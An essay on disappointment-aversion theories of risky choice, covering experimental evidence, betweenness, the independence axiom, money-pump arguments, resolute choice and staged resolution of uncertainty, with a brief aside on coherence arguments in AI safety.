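Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt devised a way to measure beta without assuming any particular utility function. They used data from 40 French economics students who chose between gambles on money, and 51 Spanish economics students who chose between medical treatments that might give them different numbers of years to live.

For gains of money, a student compared two gambles. One paid 1,000 francs with probability two thirds and otherwise 500. The other paid a larger sum with probability two thirds and otherwise nothing. The experimenters looked for the larger sum that made the two equally good, then repeated the comparison with that sum in place of the 1,000 francs. Each increase in the sum adds the same amount of utility, because it makes up for losing the same 500 francs with the same probability. For each sum between the lowest and the highest, they then looked for a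 gamble between those two extremes that the student found as good as having the sum for certain. A student who needs a 60% chance of the highest sum to give up the one halfway between the extremes in utility has a beta of 0.5.

If the theory is right, each student's five answers should give the same beta, apart from random error, but they didn't. As the probability of the better outcome rose, the share of students with a positive beta went from 37.5% to 97.5% for gains, from 5% to 72.5% for losses and from 4.2% to 91.3% for years of life. People seemed drawn to long shots and wary of gambles they would probably win. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt find this intuitive, since people don't count on a slim chance and so aren't very disappointed when it fails.

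A single beta can't produce both attitudes, and neither can a single k in Bell's linear formula. Of the disappointment models Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's fits the pattern. It can do so because, for a gamble with two outcomes, a function like the cubic one in the previous section makes expected elation larger than expected disappointment when the chance of winning is below one half, and smaller when the chance is above it. But Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt checked only the direction of the effect. They had no way to measure Loomes and Sugden's function, so their data don't show how well it would fit.

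### Tests of betweenness and of fit

The experimental evidence for the theory is more mixed than Bellini and colleagues suggest when they write that it performs well. In 1994 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho tested betweenness and found systematic violations. But according to a review by Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, when Camerer and Ho allowed for random error, the theory fitted their data about as well as prospect theory, the leading descriptive account of risky choice. John Hey and Chris Orme, also in 1994, found that the theory fitted their own data poorly, with positive estimates of beta for some people and negative ones for others. In a 2002 study by Andrea Morone and Ulrich Schmidt, the theory was the most accurate of several at predicting the prices at which people would buy and sell lotteries.

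Pavlo Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the violations of betweenness found in earlier experiments. If betweenness holds, a mixture is closer in value to either of its components than the components are to each other, so people will make more mistakes when the mixture is one of the options. These errors needn't cancel out, so the violations can be lopsided even if nobody truly likes or dislikes mixing.

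*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, however, found "virtually no support" for disappointment aversion in an experiment where each participant made 100 choices between pairs of lotteries. Expected utility or rank-dependent utility described almost everyone, and rank-dependent utility described the majority. In rank-dependent utility, an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking from worst to best.

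Recent experiments also find violations in the direction that a positive beta rules out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that a positive beta implies a condition called negative certainty independence: if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it remains at least as good when both are mixed with something else in the same proportion. Together with betweenness, this rules out choosing B and C in Allais's problem and in the versions with an even split, where people tend to choose B and C. A negative beta allows B and C but rules out A and D. A population could show both patterns if some people had a positive beta and others a negative one, but no one person could show both.

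Honda and Sun (2026), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, cite evidence that this is a real problem. The most common pattern in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment combined the usual common ratio preference, which needs a positive beta, with a reverse common consequence preference, which needs a negative one. It also included a preference for mixtures, which betweenness forbids. In a 2024 study by Jain and Nielsen, a substantial share of the violations of independence went against negative certainty independence.

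Honda and Sun add another test. One gamble offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200, a second offers a 10% chance of $150, and both otherwise pay nothing. Someone might prefer the first gamble but switch to the second when both otherwise pay $90. Participants in their experiment showed reversals of this type. Gul's theory rules out the switch if the person values both $90 versions at less than $100, because the same outcomes then disappoint, with the same probability, before and after the change. Anyone who is risk-averse meets this condition, since both $90 versions pay $96 on average.

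One response is to give up betweenness as well. *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory of decision making under risk* returns to expected utility as the reference point and adds a second parameter for the attraction of long shots. It can accommodate the Allais pattern with the original probabilities, the reverse pattern with even splits, and violations of betweenness. This added flexibility may not be enough, though. Honda and Sun also cite a 2025 experiment by Dembo and colleagues, in which people divided budgets between payoffs in three possible states of the world. For the vast majority, failures to rank options consistently or to respect stochastic dominance were larger than failures of independence. All these disappointment theories give every lottery a single value, so they can explain inconsistent rankings only as mistakes.

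## Whether a coherent agent can be averse to disappointment

The best-known argument that people who avoid disappointment are making a mistake has two premises:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, someone who knows those preferences can exploit the agent.
2. Nobody can exploit a rational agent in this way.

One argument for expected utility is that an agent who violates its axioms can be exploited, so a rational agent satisfies them and maximizes expected utility. The exploitation is usually a money pump, a sequence of choices, known in advance, in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the argument at book length, with pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to a pump for continuity.

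Since Steve Omohundro's work in 2007, AI safety researchers have made the same argument about sufficiently advanced AI systems. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended a version of it against criticism from Rohin Shah. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect AI agents to maximize expected utility, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that they do.

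Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and money pumps link the axioms to exploitation only with further assumptions. Thornley mainly disputes the money pump for completeness. An agent that can't compare some options can escape it by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This doesn't help disappointment theories, which keep completeness and transitivity, so for them the argument depends on independence.

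### Whether disappointment is part of the outcome

In March 2026, Thornley made a simpler point in a comment on Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom*. Someone who would feel extra disappointment on losing in lottery B can rationally choose A over B and D over C. These choices don't violate independence, because "nothing, with extra disappointment" is a different outcome from "nothing". The person maximizes expected utility once we count the disappointment as part of the outcome.

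Loomes and Sugden's formula fits this reading well, because it already counts feelings as part of what the agent gets.

Kendiukhov replied that the same move can explain away any violation of the axiom. If an outcome can include any feature of its context, no pattern of choices could violate the axiom, so it can't be used to show that anyone is choosing badly. The axiom does rule out some patterns of choice, including the Allais choices, if outcomes are sums of money or years of life.

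Gustafsson's rule avoids both extremes by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Disappointment is unpleasant, and it's hard to see why a rational person would have to be indifferent to it, so the rule allows Thornley's redescription. But it wouldn't allow every redescription. Suppose someone thinks getting nothing is worse in B than in D, even though they would feel the same either way. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about an option one could have taken earlier, because that loss is a sunk cost. The same seems true of a prize one could have won, and if so, the rule counts getting nothing in B and getting nothing in D as the same outcome.

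This answers the charge of emptiness, but whether the Allais choices violate independence then depends on what it is reasonable to care about. Gustafsson accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post suggested testing whether feelings explain the choices by replacing the chooser's own winnings with something good that the chooser will never hear about, such as a donation to charity. If people still choose A and D, disappointment can't be the reason. Thornley didn't know of any such study, though one reader said they would still choose A and D.

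Putting disappointment into the outcome also creates a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including each outcome for certain. But nobody can be certain of getting "nothing, with the disappointment of losing B", because someone who knows they will get nothing has no hope of getting B. Describing the outcome as "nothing, plus a miserable afternoon" avoids this, since afternoons can be miserable for other reasons. But a lottery over outcomes like this would raise and dash hopes of its own, so many of the combinations the theorem requires would still be impossible. Loomes and Sugden assume that their agent maximizes average satisfaction, and the theorem can't be used to derive this.

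This applies only to agents with feelings. A company or computer program that feels nothing has no disappointment to add to its outcomes. It can still have Gul's preferences, but then it really does violate independence.

### A pump against Gul's agent

The agent from the previous section, with β = 1, assigns utility 1 to $1 million and 1.15 to $5 million. It holds lottery C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and can swap it for lottery D, a 10% chance of $5 million. It values C at 0.0582 and D at 0.0605, so it pays a small fee to swap.

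The exploiter now draws one of the hundred tickets, but at first reveals only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, the agent gets nothing. If it is, the agent has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth 0.958 to it. A sure $1 million is worth 1, so it pays a second fee to swap. Either way, the agent gets exactly what C would have paid, minus one fee in the first case and two in the second.

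Economists had long defended independence by saying that anyone who violates it could be led to "make book against himself" like this. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out when this is true. The agents in the paper have complete, transitive and continuous preferences and never prefer a dominated lottery. An outsider can reveal the result of a lottery in stages and offer swaps along the way. Green proved two main results:

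- If the agent's starting wealth is risky and the outsider can see how the risk turns out, any failure of independence is exploitable from some starting point. The agent may lose money and can't gain any.
- If the agent starts with a sure sum, the outsider can lead it to something that the sum dominates only if its preferences violate quasi-convexity, meaning that it sometimes likes a mixture of two lotteries better than either one.

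Quasi-convexity protects the agent from a certain loss. It ensures that if the agent accepts a lottery in place of a sure sum, at least one of the lottery's branches is as good as that sum. The same is true of every later swap, so some path always leads to a final payment at least as large as the original sum.

Gul's theory keeps quasi-convexity, so no one can use a money pump in this way against an agent who follows the theory and starts with a sure sum. The pump above worked only because the agent started with C.

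The agent in the kinked model is less safe. Green doesn't discuss disappointment theories, but the proof of the second result gives a method that we can apply to L1 and L2, the lotteries that each had a value of 0.855 when k was 0.5. An even mixture of them had a value of 0.8595.

This agent is indifferent between the mixture and a sure sum with utility 0.8595, so it will swap the sure sum for the mixture plus a tiny bonus. A coin flip then decides whether it gets L1 or L2. Both lotteries are worth 0.855 to the agent, so it will swap whichever it gets for a sure 0.855 plus another tiny bonus. If a unit of utility is $1 million, the agent has gone from $859,500 to $855,000, apart from the bonuses. Yet it never chooses a dominated lottery in a single choice.

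Green concludes that the case for quasi-convexity is strong, but that the case for independence receives only "a qualified bolstering", because an agent may never hold the risks that make it exploitable. This gives Gul's agent only limited protection, since anyone with a job, a house or shares has risky wealth. An exploiter would still need the right risk and would have to know the agent's preferences.

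Gustafsson considers the likelihood of a money pump irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. The likelihood does matter for predictions about AI. As Thornley points out, those predictions depend on advanced systems satisfying the axioms, and developers have little reason to remove a weakness that nobody is likely to exploit.

### Foresight

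So far, the agent has treated each offer as if it were the last. If it knows which offers will follow, it can see that swapping C for D will bring it back to C with less money, so it refuses. The agent with a sure 0.8595 can likewise see that it would end up with 0.855.

Gustafsson gets around this by charging the agent at the start. Suppose Gul's agent holds D, and the exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven, the exploiter will offer it $1 million for its 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to holding C. It prefers D minus the fee to C, and will pay a fee worth up to 0.0023 units of utility. But it could have kept D without paying by refusing both offers.

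Kendiukhov wrote that foresight protects an agent from money pumps, but withdrew the claim after Thornley pointed out that an agent with foresight can still end up paying for something it could have kept.

Another of Gustafsson's money pumps works against anyone who chooses A over B and D over C, whatever theory explains the choices. The agent starts with a coin flip between B and C. After the flip, the exploiter will offer to swap B for A, or C for D, for a fee, and the agent will accept either offer. But a coin flip between A and D gives the same chances as one between B and C (50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing), so the agent would be paying for no change in its chances. If it foresees this, it will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid the later offers.

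Both of these pumps start from risky wealth. When the same design starts from a sure sum, the disappointment theories again differ. In Bell's linear model with k = 0.5, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth $375. Suppose an agent with these preferences has $375 and knows that the exploiter is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the exploiter will offer to trade this gamble, with $1 added to both payoffs, for the $375.

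The agent would accept, because it values the improved gamble at $376. Before the coin flip, however, it values the whole prospect at only about $368, less than either the $375 or the gamble. It will therefore pay $5 to call off the flip, and ends up with $370 when it could have kept $375.

Gul's agent has no reason to pay in a case like this. Betweenness implies that if every option in a mixture is at least as good as the sum the agent holds, the mixture is too. If the agent can always keep that sum, it can't consider the prospect of later offers worse than the sum itself.

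### Sticking to the plan

The agent could also decide at the start to keep D and then refuse the $1 million when the exploiter offers it. This defence, which Kendiukhov prefers, is known as resolute choice. It requires giving up the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which Etchart-Vincent (2002) calls consequentialism in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*.

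Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to the money-pump argument. If the agent still prefers the $1 million when it refuses the money, it is acting against its own preferences. If making the plan changes its preferences, it has escaped only by abandoning the ones that the argument was meant to criticise. If the plan makes it unable to accept, it had an option to bind itself that wasn't part of the original problem. The agent might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons for the plan no longer apply.

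Kendiukhov replies that an agent's preferences can be about the whole course of events from the beginning. Such an agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them when it carries out its plan.

Disappointment theory can make this reply more specific. Gul's agent wants the $1 million after the first announcement because it now measures disappointment against its new, much better prospects. If it kept its old reference point of 0.0605, the $1 million would still be worth 1, but the 10/11 chance of $5 million would be worth about 1.04. The agent would then prefer the gamble and keep it, so the money pump would fail.

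People's expectations may well lag behind the news for a while, but someone who has just learned that they have a 10/11 chance of $5 million would probably start to count on it quite soon. An agent without feelings would need some other reason to let tickets that can no longer come up affect its choice, and it's not obvious what that reason would be.

### Hearing the news in stages

According to Etchart-Vincent, the agent can also stop treating a lottery that unfolds in stages as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. Dillenberger (2009) studies such agents in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*. They work backwards, replacing each later lottery with its certainty equivalent and then valuing the first stage as an ordinary lottery.

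Gul's agent with β = 1 treats two-stage D as an 11% chance of something worth 0.958. It values this at 0.0558, which is less than it values C, so it won't pay to swap C for two-stage D. It would still choose D over C if a single draw decided the outcome. The agent can therefore show the Allais pattern without making a plan it will later want to abandon.

But the agent now dislikes hearing news gradually. It would give up almost 8% of D's value to avoid the first announcement. Dillenberger shows that agents with a positive β always prefer uncertainty to be resolved all at once.

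Resolving a lottery in more stages can lower its value much further. With β = 1 and utility equal to money, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth $333 if a single draw settles it. If the agent must instead survive ten equally risky rounds, with the same overall chance of winning, the lottery is worth only about $261. Dillenberger proves that with enough stages of the right kind, the value of any lottery can come arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

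Some people behave a bit like this. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Bellemare, Krause, Kröger and Zhang in which all participants had to keep their own investment fixed for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result of every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final result.

An expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to refuse free information, since it can ignore what it learns. Gul's agent, if it values lotteries stage by stage, may refuse partial information even when it would be useful. But it never prefers partial or no information to full information, because full information resolves all the uncertainty at once and lets it choose the best action. A patient with these preferences might refuse a test that only changes the estimated odds of a disease, but accept one that gives a definite answer.

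Whether it is irrational to pay to hear the result in a single announcement, rather than in stages, depends on what counts as part of the outcome. A person who would suffer through every round of bad news has a good reason to pay. An agent without feelings would pay and still face the same chances of the same prizes, and it would sometimes give up useful information as well.
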